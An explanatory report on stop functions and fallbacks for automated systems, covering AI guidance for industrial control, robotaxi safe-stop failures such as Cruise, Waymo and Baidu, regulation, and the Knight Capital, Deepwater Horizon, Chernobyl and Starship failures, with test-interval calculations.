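Cooling is a fairly safe place to try this because a building warms up over minutes, which gives the old rules time to take over. In Spain, the voltage went from normal to out of control in little more than a minute, so a fallback there would have had to act within seconds.

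In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote it. The agencies accept that prediction software can help run a plant, for example by spotting a generator that is about to fail, but they say large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

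They want operators to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved in the decision. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before anyone notices. Where AI does change the control logic, they suggest using safety limits or readings from a separate sensor to trigger human review. Such review suits decisions that can wait, such as when to service a pump, but it cannot replace a relay or a safety instrumented system, which exist because people react too slowly.

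Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and the company should decide in advance how poor the AI's results have to be before it switches. Its emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. Returning to manual control is hard because people lose skills they don't use. The agencies recognise this and recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature reading or the sound of the machine.

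For monitoring, they recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs, setting safe limits for the equipment, and watching for gradual changes in the AI's accuracy. Operators should know how many of its alarms are false compared with real faults. They also advise sending data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. That would also close off one route an intruder could use to reach the plant's controllers.

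The agencies ask companies to try the AI on test equipment first, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the working plant. Companies should also check for side effects such as delays, and keep evaluating the AI afterwards. But the section on testing does not include trials of the switch back to conventional control. A company could follow it closely and still not discover until an emergency that the old controller has the wrong settings, or that nobody on the night shift has run the plant by hand. The guidance is voluntary, and a company can add such a trial by switching off the AI on a quiet day with experienced operators standing by.

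## What is a safe stop for a driverless vehicle?

Whether a driverless car has stopped safely depends on where it is, who is near it or under it, and how many other cars have stopped at the same time.

### From a fault to a standstill

A fallback begins when the vehicle's software detects that it can't keep driving normally. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, gives two triggers: a failure that keeps the system from driving reliably, and leaving the operating domain. A broken camera is a failure, while thick fog takes a working car out of its domain. Fog usually gives more warning, so the car has more time to find a good place to stop.

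The software then has to work out what the vehicle can still do and choose a manoeuvre:

| Manoeuvre | When it suits | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | The car can hardly sense its surroundings, or someone may be under it | Brakes | Traffic behind hits the car or can't get past |
| Pull over | The car can still steer and check the space beside it | Brakes, steering, and sensors on that side | The car hits something on the way to the kerb |
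| Drive on slowly to a better place | The fault is mild, or the car is in a tunnel or on a railway crossing | Nearly everything | A second fault occurs on the way |

Suppose a robotaxi in the left lane of a city street loses its laser scanner. Its cameras and radar still cover the road, so it slows down, waits for a gap in the right lane and pulls over at a free stretch of kerb. If the cameras and radar on its right side fail too, it can't check that lane, and stopping where it is becomes the better choice. If the main computer fails, the car can't choose where to stop, and a simple backup has to apply the brakes. California makes companies describe this last resort separately, as a "failure mitigation strategy" for when the driving system cannot complete its own fallback.

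California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to describe how a car in commercial service comes to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure. The description must cover keeping the car going until it reaches a suitable place and moving it a safe distance from the active lanes "to the extent practicable", which in practice the company's software determines.

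The manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, which California defines only by the risk of a crash. A car parked across the doors of a fire station could meet that definition. The DMV therefore separately requires companies testing driverless cars to report every month on cars that got stuck, including whether a car blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire station, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks.

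### Advice is not remote driving

California's rules distinguish two ways that staff in a control room can help a car. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal, or tells it to fall back to a minimal risk condition, but the car's software still steers and brakes. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time.

If a parked lorry blocks the lane, a remote assistant can confirm that the lorry isn't about to move and that the car may cross the centre line. The software then waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic and drives round the lorry. A remote driver would have to find the gap and steer the car themselves.

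Network delay affects remote assistance and remote driving differently. If an assistant's answer arrives two seconds late, a stationary car waits two seconds longer. But if a remote driver's video is half a second old and the car is moving at 5 metres per second, the driver sees the road from 2.5 metres behind the car's current position. California wants the safety case for a driverless car to include both the average and the maximum delay. The maximum matters more for remote driving, because a link that is usually fast can still freeze at a junction.

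A remote driver needs a special permit and must have held a valid driving licence for three years, while an assistant needs only a valid licence. Both must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there, so each has a kill switch for a single vehicle, which works only while the vehicle is connected.

A driverless car waiting for a remote assistant's answer is also stopped, and if it waits in the middle of a junction, it blocks the drivers behind it as much as a broken-down car would.

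### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

That evening in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash.

Exponent found that the robotaxi could not have predicted the first collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit the woman, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. It could have made an emergency stop in place at that point, Carrier Management (2024) reports. But the software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision and began to pull over, an explanation Cruise also gave when it released the Quinn Emanuel report. The car dragged the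 woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 miles per hour (12.4 km/h). *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reports that it came to rest with a rear wheel on her legs.

Pulling over makes sense after a sideswipe, because a car that stays in its lane may get hit again. After a frontal impact with a person, any movement can make the injuries worse. Pulling over with someone under the car can kill them, which is a far worse mistake than blocking a lane for a while after a sideswipe. When the software is unsure what the car has hit, it should therefore keep the car where it is until a person has checked. The check has to come before the car moves, because covering 20 feet at a steady 7.7 miles per hour takes less than two seconds. Even if the real manoeuvre took twice as long, a remote assistant would hardly have time to look at the video.

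The manoeuvre also had almost no potential benefit. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not recognise this because its estimate of the car's position was wrong, CGTN (2024) reports. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a wide-angle camera from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Exponent found no fault in the sensors or the maintenance, so a hardware self-test would probably have found nothing wrong. The case seems to fall under ISO 21448, the vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a broken part.

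Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact. Cruise said in January 2024 that it had updated its software to address the underlying problems.

By then, the DMV had suspended Cruise's permission to drive without a person on board. It did so on 24 October 2023, according to Luu's summary of the report to the Cruise and General Motors boards. The DMV claimed that Cruise had not disclosed the movement after the first impact and had played a video showing only part of the accident. Anyone who saw only the first halt could reasonably have thought the stop function had worked.

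### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Two years later a blackout exposed a different weakness, this time in cars that were working properly. An outage at the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

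But sometimes a car asked a person to confirm its choice. With so many traffic signals dark at once, the requests piled up, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo blames the dark traffic lights for most of the gridlock. That is plausible, but its account doesn't include the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't tell how much its cars added. Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff may then have to free the cars in the right order, which is hard if their system treats each car as a separate case. For example, correctly answering a request from the third car in a row doesn't help if the first car hasn't moved.

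As the outage went on and the city asked people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service in the area. It directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

### How a fleet outruns its assistants

A hypothetical example shows how quickly a backlog like this can form. A company has 600 robotaxis on the road and 20 remote assistants. Each request takes an assistant one minute, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request for every two hours of driving, which comes to about five a minute across the fleet and leaves about 15 assistants idle.

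In a blackout, each car sends four requests for every hour of driving. At first 40 requests arrive each minute and the assistants answer 20, so the number of waiting cars grows by about 20 a minute. The growth slows because waiting cars send no new requests, and it stops when 300 cars are driving and 300 are standing still, since 300 driving cars send exactly 20 requests a minute. The assistants are then dealing with 20 of the stationary cars, and the other 280 wait an average of 14 minutes.

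| Situation | Minutes per answer | Cars driving | Cars stopped | Average wait before an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 600 cars | 1 | 595 | 5 | Almost none |
| Blackout, 600 cars | 1 | 300 | 300 | 14 minutes |
| Blackout, 600 cars, harder questions | 2 | 150 | 450 | 43 minutes |
| Blackout, 1,200 cars | 1 | 300 | 900 | 44 minutes |

Once all the assistants are busy, their capacity alone limits how many cars can keep driving. Doubling the fleet then adds 600 stopped cars and no moving ones. Jammed streets lower that limit further, because an assistant who has to study a confusing junction for two minutes can help only half as many cars.

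The company could hire 20 more assistants, who would sit idle on most days, or it could cut the number of requests. Halving the requests would bring the load down to roughly what the staff can handle, and the long queue would disappear. Waymo's main change should reduce requests by sending its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

The drawback is that a car may go ahead where a person would have held it back. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can cross safely. But by the 3/*n* rule from the discussion of clean records, even if all 7,000 had been flawless, they would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in 2,300, or three failures in another outage of that size. People had also confirmed an unknown number of the crossings, and those show little about how safely the cars decide alone.

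Parking part of the fleet early seems the better first response. If the company in the example sends 300 of its 600 cars to the kerb as soon as the lights go out, nearly all of the other 300 can keep driving, with short waits. Almost as many cars are moving as in the unmanaged blackout, but the stopped cars don't block the road. Waymo's pause had a similar effect, but only after the backlog had formed. A circuit breaker on the queue could act sooner, for example by refusing new trips once the average wait passes 30 seconds.

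### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

Unlike the San Francisco cars, which were waiting for answers, the cars that stopped in the road in Wuhan could not move at all. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, and began stopping at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video, published by the news outlet The Paper and reported by Reuters, that at least 100 cars were affected. Caixin put the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars in late 2024, so perhaps a tenth of them or less had stopped.

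Police called the event a "system failure" and said that passengers had got out safely, nobody was hurt, and the cause was still under investigation. The term is broad enough to cover a dead server, a bad software update or a lost network connection.

Press reports gave more specific but weaker explanations. Apollo Go's customer service blamed network abnormalities, according to EVMagz, but a representative told City News Service that they knew of no widespread malfunction (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). Internet Info Agency's (2026) summary cited unnamed experts who thought the likely cause was a break in the communication links. Baidu had not made a statement when these first reports appeared.

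Press accounts of the passengers' experience also go further than the police notice. Gioino (2026) writes in Fortune that some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The doors did open, but some passengers were understandably hesitant to get out in the main lanes of an expressway. Internet Info Agency adds that the app still showed trips as running normally and that passengers could not reach customer service for long periods. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that videos showed other vehicles running into the back of stopped robotaxis.

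If a lost connection was the cause, every car may have done what its designers intended. Stopping a car when it loses the heartbeat signal from the control room is reasonable for one car in a mobile dead spot on a quiet street. When the whole network fails, the same rule stops every connected car within seconds, wherever it is. A car that can drive unaided for another few minutes could leave the expressway before stopping. California's rules require a backup communications network and a description of what the car can do after losing its link. Neither requirement would have helped if the fault was in the driving software.

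Counting stops per car hides events in which many cars stop together. Suppose a fleet has 100 stops in traffic lanes in a month. If the stops are independent, there are about three a day, and a crew can deal with each one. If they share a cause, all 100 can happen on the same evening, with the same monthly rate. Ten recovery crews that need 30 minutes per car would then take five hours to clear the road, assuming they can get through the traffic. This would be a defeater for a safety case that supports only the claim "a stopped car is off the road within 30 minutes". The safety case also needs a separate claim about many cars stopping together.

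China's regulators suspended new licences across the industry for robotaxis that drive without human supervision, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. The suspension limits how fast fleets grow but does not affect the cars already on the road.

### Emergency rules in California and Texas

California's new rules came into force after the blackout, but work on them had started well before it. A bill from the 2023–2024 session already included the emergency telephone line and the geofencing described below (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). In April 2025, the DMV published its official reasons for a wider revision (California DMV, 2025). The state approved the revised rules on 28 April 2026, including the safety case requirement that the DMV had proposed the year before (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,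 Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

Since 1 July 2026, companies seeking permits for ordinary-sized driverless cars have had to certify that police and fire crews can reach their remote staff within 30 seconds, by telephone or through a voice device on the car. Those staff must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, move it as an officer directs or let the officer move it.

The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, not to requests from the cars. In the invented blackout, a fire captain whose call joined the ordinary queue would wait 14 minutes, so the company must either answer these calls first or assign separate staff to them. The rules require a company to describe how it decides how many assistants must be available, but they set no minimum. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, hours or area without suspending its permit, and a smaller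 fleet sends fewer requests.

Local emergency officials can also send a geofencing message, which closes an area, such as the streets around a fire, to driverless cars. The company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, though cars in a traffic jam may take far longer to get out. A car that has lost its connection won't receive the instruction, so someone at the scene has to move it. Companies must therefore publish a plan that explains to emergency crews how to approach a car, switch off its autonomous mode and get it off the road. They must also train the crews and review the plan every year.

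In its monthly reports on stuck test cars, a company must state whether several of its cars were blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other. This would identify a cluster like the one in North Beach in 2023. If a hundred cars stopped across a city, the company might answer "no" for all of them, but the DMV could still find the pattern by comparing the times and coordinates in the reports.

Texas asks for less detail. Since 28 May 2026, a 2025 law has required companies to hold a state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) also announced a public complaints process. Applicants certify that each vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition after a system failure, according to the department's application guide (Texas DMV, 2026). They must also have given the state police a plan for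 how emergency services should deal with the vehicle.

Texas cities can't add rules about where robotaxis may stop, because state law bars local regulation. Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026) reports that first responders and University of Texas researchers want the state to go further. The state could start with the certification on stopping, which covers each vehicle separately. A company could truthfully sign it for every car it owns without having a plan for a hundred of them stopping on the same evening.

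## Why is a documented kill switch not enough?

A certificate can show that a system has a stop function, but not that someone will be ready to use it, that its parts still work, that it reduces the danger in every state the system can reach, or that it acts in time. Investigators have examined four failures in detail, and failing to meet one of these conditions was central to each. Only the shutdown button at Chernobyl was a kill switch in the strict sense. The oil rig Deepwater Horizon and the rocket Starship had automatic stop functions. The broker Knight Capital had limits and monitors, but no agreed way to halt the program that went wrong.

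### Knight Capital: nobody ready to act

On 1 August 2012 a fault in its order router cost Knight more than $460 million. The router split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the router's servers. Power Peg's stop function kept a running count of shares traded and ended the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this count to an earlier point in the software, which disabled it for Power Peg, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

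In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install the new code on one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived.

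After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending child orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and built up a short position of about $3.15 billion in others. Another part of its system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

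Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but nobody had linked it to anything that could block an order. If the trades had built up evenly, they would have passed that limit within the first second. The router had a price cap, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the open, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

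The SEC found that Knight lacked:

- a control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it
- procedures to halt the router in response to its own abnormal activity
- a capital limit for the whole firm that would automatically block further orders
- procedures to guide staff through a serious incident.

The SEC wrote that Knight's technology staff should have had clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Nothing in the SEC's order suggests that disconnecting the router was technically difficult. One of Knight's trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

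Without that guidance, the technology staff tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. If the staff had disconnected the router first, the same mistake would have sent no orders to the market.

Disconnecting the router would have meant losing business, since it handled at least 1 per cent of American share trading. That gives an engineer a reason to spend another minute looking for the fault. But the loss averaged about $10 million a minute while the router ran. A rule for when to disconnect it, set in advance by someone with the authority to accept lost business, could have saved most of the money.

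Knight had reviewed its controls to comply with Rule 15c3-5, the American rule on brokers' access to exchanges. The reviewers mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The certificate should have stated that the controls themselves complied, but the chief executive did not notice the drafting mistake.

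An earlier loss had given Knight reason to check its systems more widely. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster recovery exercise, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a check of the test data, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 trading.

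### Deepwater Horizon: faults that nobody could see

A blowout preventer is a stack of heavy valves on the seabed that can close an oil well. The one beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico had an automatic emergency function called the deadman. If the rig lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure, the deadman would use batteries and stored pressure on the seabed to drive two blades through the drill pipe and seal the well. Either of two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could do this alone.

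On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the well and exploded on the rig, killing 11 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes wiring faults in both pods. In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires probably made the electronics register a lost connection to the rig. The pod then ran on its own 27-volt battery while it waited for the hydraulic pressure to drop, which drained the battery before the accident.

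In the yellow pod, the valve that sets off the blades had two coils, so that it could still open if one failed. Someone had wired the coils to work against each other, so the valve stayed shut when both were switched on.

Another fault probably cancelled this one out. A separate computer controlled each coil, and one computer's 9-volt battery was so weak that it probably gave out in the cold of the deep sea. The other coil could then open the valve alone. A few minutes before the deadman would have fired, the crew had sealed the well with a different part of the preventer. The Board thinks the deadman most likely did fire, but the pipe had buckled to one side and the blades only partly cut it. This punctured the pipe, and the oil and gas began to flow again.

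The Board cannot rule out every other explanation, and its account contradicts earlier investigations. Part of the disagreement comes from a misleading test. Examiners confused two switch settings on their equipment, so they powered both coils when they meant to power one, and one when they meant to power both. Some investigators therefore concluded that the valve worked with both coils on, despite the wrong wiring. A second, court-ordered examination revealed the mistake.

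Engineers call this kind of fault a hidden failure, because it shows only when someone tests the stop function or needs it. Once a week, the crew tested the parts of the preventer they used for everyday drilling. At the time, neither American regulations nor industry guidance required testing the deadman, and the crew had no way to check the charge of its batteries.

Having two pods also made it easier for a fault to stay hidden. An industry standard written after the accident requires a trial of the whole deadman function, but the trial succeeds if either pod works. Suppose each pod fails independently in one emergency out of ten. Both then fail in one emergency out of 100. If one pod is already dead, the function fails in one emergency out of ten, but a trial still succeeds nine times out of ten. The manufacturer's factory test checked each of the four computers in the two pods separately,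 and neither pod could have passed it with the wiring that investigators found.

Regular tests can miss a fault, as they did at BP's Texas City refinery before its 2005 explosion. Technicians checked a high-level alarm every six months, typically by pushing its float up with a metal rod. This hid a defect in the float that probably kept the alarm silent when the equipment overfilled. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid instead, which would have tested whether the float could rise by itself.

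### Chernobyl: a shutdown that sped up the reaction

Reactivity describes whether a nuclear chain reaction is growing or dying away. Operators lower it by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. At Chernobyl, most of these rods had graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the reactor core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it.

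Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. As a fully raised rod started down, its graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel, and the reaction there sped up. The size of the effect depended on how many rods were already in the core. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), from the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, includes a Soviet commission's figures, calculated after the accident:

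| Equivalent number of rods already in the core | First effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 | A strong fall in reactivity |
| About 15, the permitted minimum | Only a limited fall during the first six seconds |
| 7 | A rise during the first eight seconds |

The operators could not easily tell which row applied, because the instruments that calculated the figure were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce it. They also thought the minimum was mainly for keeping power evenly spread through the core, and did not know that the shutdown button depended on it.

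On 26 April 1986, during a turbine test at Chernobyl, the operators had raised almost all the control rods, leaving fewer in the reactor core than the minimum allowed. They pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1:23:40, and the alarms for a runaway rise in power came on three seconds later, according to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. At their normal speed of 0.4 metres per second, they had moved at most 1.2 metres when the alarms came on, and they never reached the bottom.

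It remains uncertain whether the button caused the explosion. The pumps were slowing down, so more of the cooling water turned to steam, which also raised reactivity in this reactor. The IAEA's advisory group considers the movement of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but adds that the answer hardly matters, because the flaw could have caused the accident even if it did not. That is the right way to judge a stop function, because operators need to be able to press a shutdown button without first working out whether it will help.

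Engineers had found the flaw well before the accident. They measured the rise in reactivity in November and December 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The commissions in charge of the start-ups proposed changing the rods and, until then, limiting how many rods operators could raise fully. The project's scientific manager warned that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief designer informed the other plants and said he would correct the design, but he did not, and the plants did not adopt the limits. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

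The measurements may have looked reassuring. A letter translated on Forgotten Chernobyl, an unofficial website, reports that lowering 24 emergency rods at Ignalina first raised reactivity by about 3 per cent of the amount at which a reaction grows too fast for rods to control. If the letter is genuine, the effect was small under the test conditions. But the reactor was just starting up, and the effect varied with the state of the core. The engineers should therefore have calculated the effect in the worst permitted state, which was one of the proposals made in 1983.

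After the accident, engineers developed and installed an emergency system that inserts its rods in 2.5 seconds, and plants began to adopt the other proposals. The 1983 tests had already revealed the danger, but nobody with authority kept the reactors out of use until someone had dealt with it. The same was true of the Nimrod, whose safety case left a fire hazard open.

### Starship: a stop that came late

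SpaceX test-launched its Starship rocket from Texas on 20 April 2023. Leaking propellant caught fire at the base of the booster and cut the connection to the main flight computer, and SpaceX lost control of the rocket, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA concludes Starship mishap investigation, 63 corrective actions needed before second flight*. The rocket carried an automatic system to destroy it if something went badly wrong.

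When the rocket left its expected path, the system issued the destruct command. The American aviation regulator wrote in its letter closing the investigation that the rocket broke up only after an "unexpected delay" (FAA, 2023). The letter doesn't give the length of the delay, but Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said it was nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023).

The monitor had detected the problem and sent the command, so someone reading only the command log would conclude that the stop had worked. But the time budget has to run until the rocket has broken up. A vehicle flying at 300 metres per second (an invented figure) covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. Planners who had allowed for five seconds would have expected it to break up 13.5 kilometres earlier.

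SpaceX ran the investigation itself under FAA oversight and listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the destruct system. According to SpaceNews, SpaceX also said it had made the system more reliable. Neither the letter nor these press accounts explain what caused the delay, so they give outsiders little basis for judging the repair.

The FAA could, however, make SpaceX act on the result, because the launch licence covered only one flight. To fly again, the company had to apply for a change to the licence and show that it had carried out the corrective actions. The engineers who measured the rods in 1983 had no similar way to force changes to the reactors.

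### What could a document review have found?

A document review means reading the designs, procedures and certificates without operating the equipment. It could have found part of the problem in at least three of the four cases:

| Kind of failure | Visible in the documents | Visible only in the system itself |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ready to act (Knight) | No rule for disconnecting the router, and limits that could not block orders | Old code on the eighth server |
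| Hidden fault (Deepwater Horizon) | No required test of the deadman | Wrong wiring and flat batteries |
| Wrong effect (Chernobyl) | Graphite that displaced water, and an 18-second insertion time | The size of the effect in a working reactor |
| Late effect (Starship) | Possibly a missing or poorly supported estimate of the break-up time | The actual delay |

Knight's missing procedures were the easiest problem to find on paper, but its reviewers started from a list of the firm's existing controls, so they could not find the missing ones that way. They could have started from the hazard and asked who would stop the router if it began sending orders without end. Finding the missed server required checking the servers themselves, because Knight's plans correctly called for new code on all eight.

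Likewise, the manufacturer's drawings showed the blowout preventer's wiring connected correctly, so studying them more carefully would only have made a reviewer more confident. But a reviewer could have found another weakness by comparing two documents. According to the manufacturer's published figures, the blades could not reliably cut the 6⅝-inch drill pipe that the rig used for all its drilling except on the day of the accident. Crew members knew this and had a manual workaround, but the automatic function could not use it.

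An outside firm assessed the rig's condition in the weeks before the explosion. Its recommendations included applying protective paint, dealing with corrosion, replacing missing valve handles and recertifying one type of seal in the preventer. But the assessment was not designed to establish whether the emergency functions would work.

The IAEA's advisory group thought an independent review would "surely" have exposed the design flaws at Chernobyl. That is believable, because the design specified both the position of the graphite and the speed of the rods. The Soviet commission also found no safety analysis of the fast shutdown system in the design documents, a gap that a reviewer could have spotted without knowing any reactor physics. A reviewer might have predicted the rise in reactivity without a test, but someone would still have had to act on the prediction.

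Before the Starship flight, a reviewer could have asked how long the vehicle would take to break up and what evidence supported the answer. The published accounts don't show whether SpaceX had a good answer. The delay was unexpected, so any estimate SpaceX had was wrong, and a reviewer working from the same calculations could easily have accepted it.

### Do these failures apply to modern autonomous systems?

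A driverless car developer could object that a Soviet reactor and an oil rig have little to do with their work. Modern software can check its own sensors and batteries every time it starts, and engineers can test a stop thousands of times in simulation. The objection is partly right, because a robotaxi that measured its backup battery every morning would have caught the kind of fault that drained the blue pod.

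Knight's router and Starship's destruct system were already autonomous software, acting without a person's approval for each order or command. Newer systems have failed in similar ways. The Cruise robotaxi's fallback made it pull over while a woman was underneath it, and Waymo cars blocked streets during the San Francisco blackout while waiting for people who could not answer in time.

Simulation can also miss faults in how equipment was built. A simulation of the blowout preventer based on the manufacturer's drawings would have had every wire in the right place, so the simulated blades would have closed every time. Simulation is better suited to finding a wrong effect, provided that it covers the unusual states in which the effect appears. For example, a simulated shutdown with 30 rods in Chernobyl's core would have shown no problem.

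Frequent software changes make some of these problems worse. Wiring usually stays the same until someone works on it, but a software update can disable a stop function on hundreds of vehicles overnight. Knight lost its running count through a change made for another purpose, and the fault caused no harm until seven years later. A company that updates its cars every month therefore has less reason to rely on last year's successful stop than the operator of an unchanged machine.

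A better objection is that these four cases are a biased sample, because investigators study stop functions that fail. If a broker disconnects a faulty router within 30 seconds, any loss may be too small for a regulator to publish an order about it. The cases therefore show how stop functions can fail, but not how often they do. To estimate the failure rate, a company has to count successful stops as well as failures.

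## How should a kill switch be tested, and how often?

A kill switch or automatic shutdown can sit unused for years, and a fault that develops in that time stays hidden until the next test or emergency. For valves, relays and batteries, a short calculation gives the test interval. Software doesn't wear out, so the most important time to test a trading firm's kill switch is after a change.

### From a failure rate to a test interval

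Suppose a shutdown valve in a chemical plant develops hidden failures at a rate λ. Technicians test it every *T* hours, find any fault and repair it immediately. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the valve has failed is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when that number is small. The chance is zero just after a test and about λ*T* just before the next one. An emergency can come at any moment in between, so the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is

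PFD = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2

If λ is 2 failures per million hours, the valve fails about once in 57 years. With a test every year, or 8,760 hours, the PFD is about 0.009, so the shutdown fails in roughly one emergency out of 114. If nobody tests the valve for ten years, the average PFD rises to about 0.08. The simple formula gives 0.088 for ten years, which is slightly too high. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* points out that the formula works only for very small failure rates.

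That calculation also assumes that each test finds every fault. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* splits the faults into those that the test can find and those that remain until someone replaces the equipment. If the yearly test finds 60 per cent of faults and the valve stays in service for ten years, the PFD is

0.6 × λ × 8,760/2 + 0.4 × λ × 87,600/2 = 0.005 + 0.035 = 0.04

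Testing every month with the same method would lower this only to about 0.036. Nearly all the risk comes from faults that the method can't find, so a better test would help more here than more frequent testing. At the Texas City refinery, for example, technicians who pushed the alarm's float up with a rod would have missed its defect however often they repeated the test.

The formula also treats λ as constant. According to Control Global's *The ins and outs of safety integrity level reliability calculations*, this assumption suits electronics but is less accurate for mechanical parts, particularly when the interval between tests is long. A valve that gets stiffer with age would be more likely to fail in its tenth year than in its first.

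### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. The bands in exida's *The Key Variables Needed for PFDavg Calculation* are:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | The example valve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | No test for ten years (0.08), or a yearly test that finds 60 per cent of faults (0.04) |
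| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | A yearly test that finds every fault (0.009) |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | |

The same valve therefore falls into level 1 or level 2 depending on how people test it. The number alone isn't enough to claim a level, because the standard also sets requirements for the design and development process.

Engineers can also calculate the test interval from the target PFD, since *T* = 2 × PFD/λ. A PFD of 0.005 requires a complete test every 5,000 hours, or about seven months. To reach level 3 with this one valve, they would have to test it more often than every six weeks.

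These bands are for functions needed no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, engineers use the probability of failure per hour instead, according to Control Global. Some trading firms may need a kill switch that often. In a 2012 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, two thirds of the proprietary trading firms interviewed had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm, according to IR Impact's *Out-of-control algorithms ‘more common than anticipated,’ says Chicago Fed study* (2012). The article doesn't give the frequency for each firm.

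### Adding a second channel

Instead of testing every six weeks, the plant could fit two valves in the same pipe, either of which can stop the flow. If the valves fail independently, the chance that both have failed at time *t* is (λ*t*)². The average over a year is (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.0001, which is 86 times lower than with one valve.

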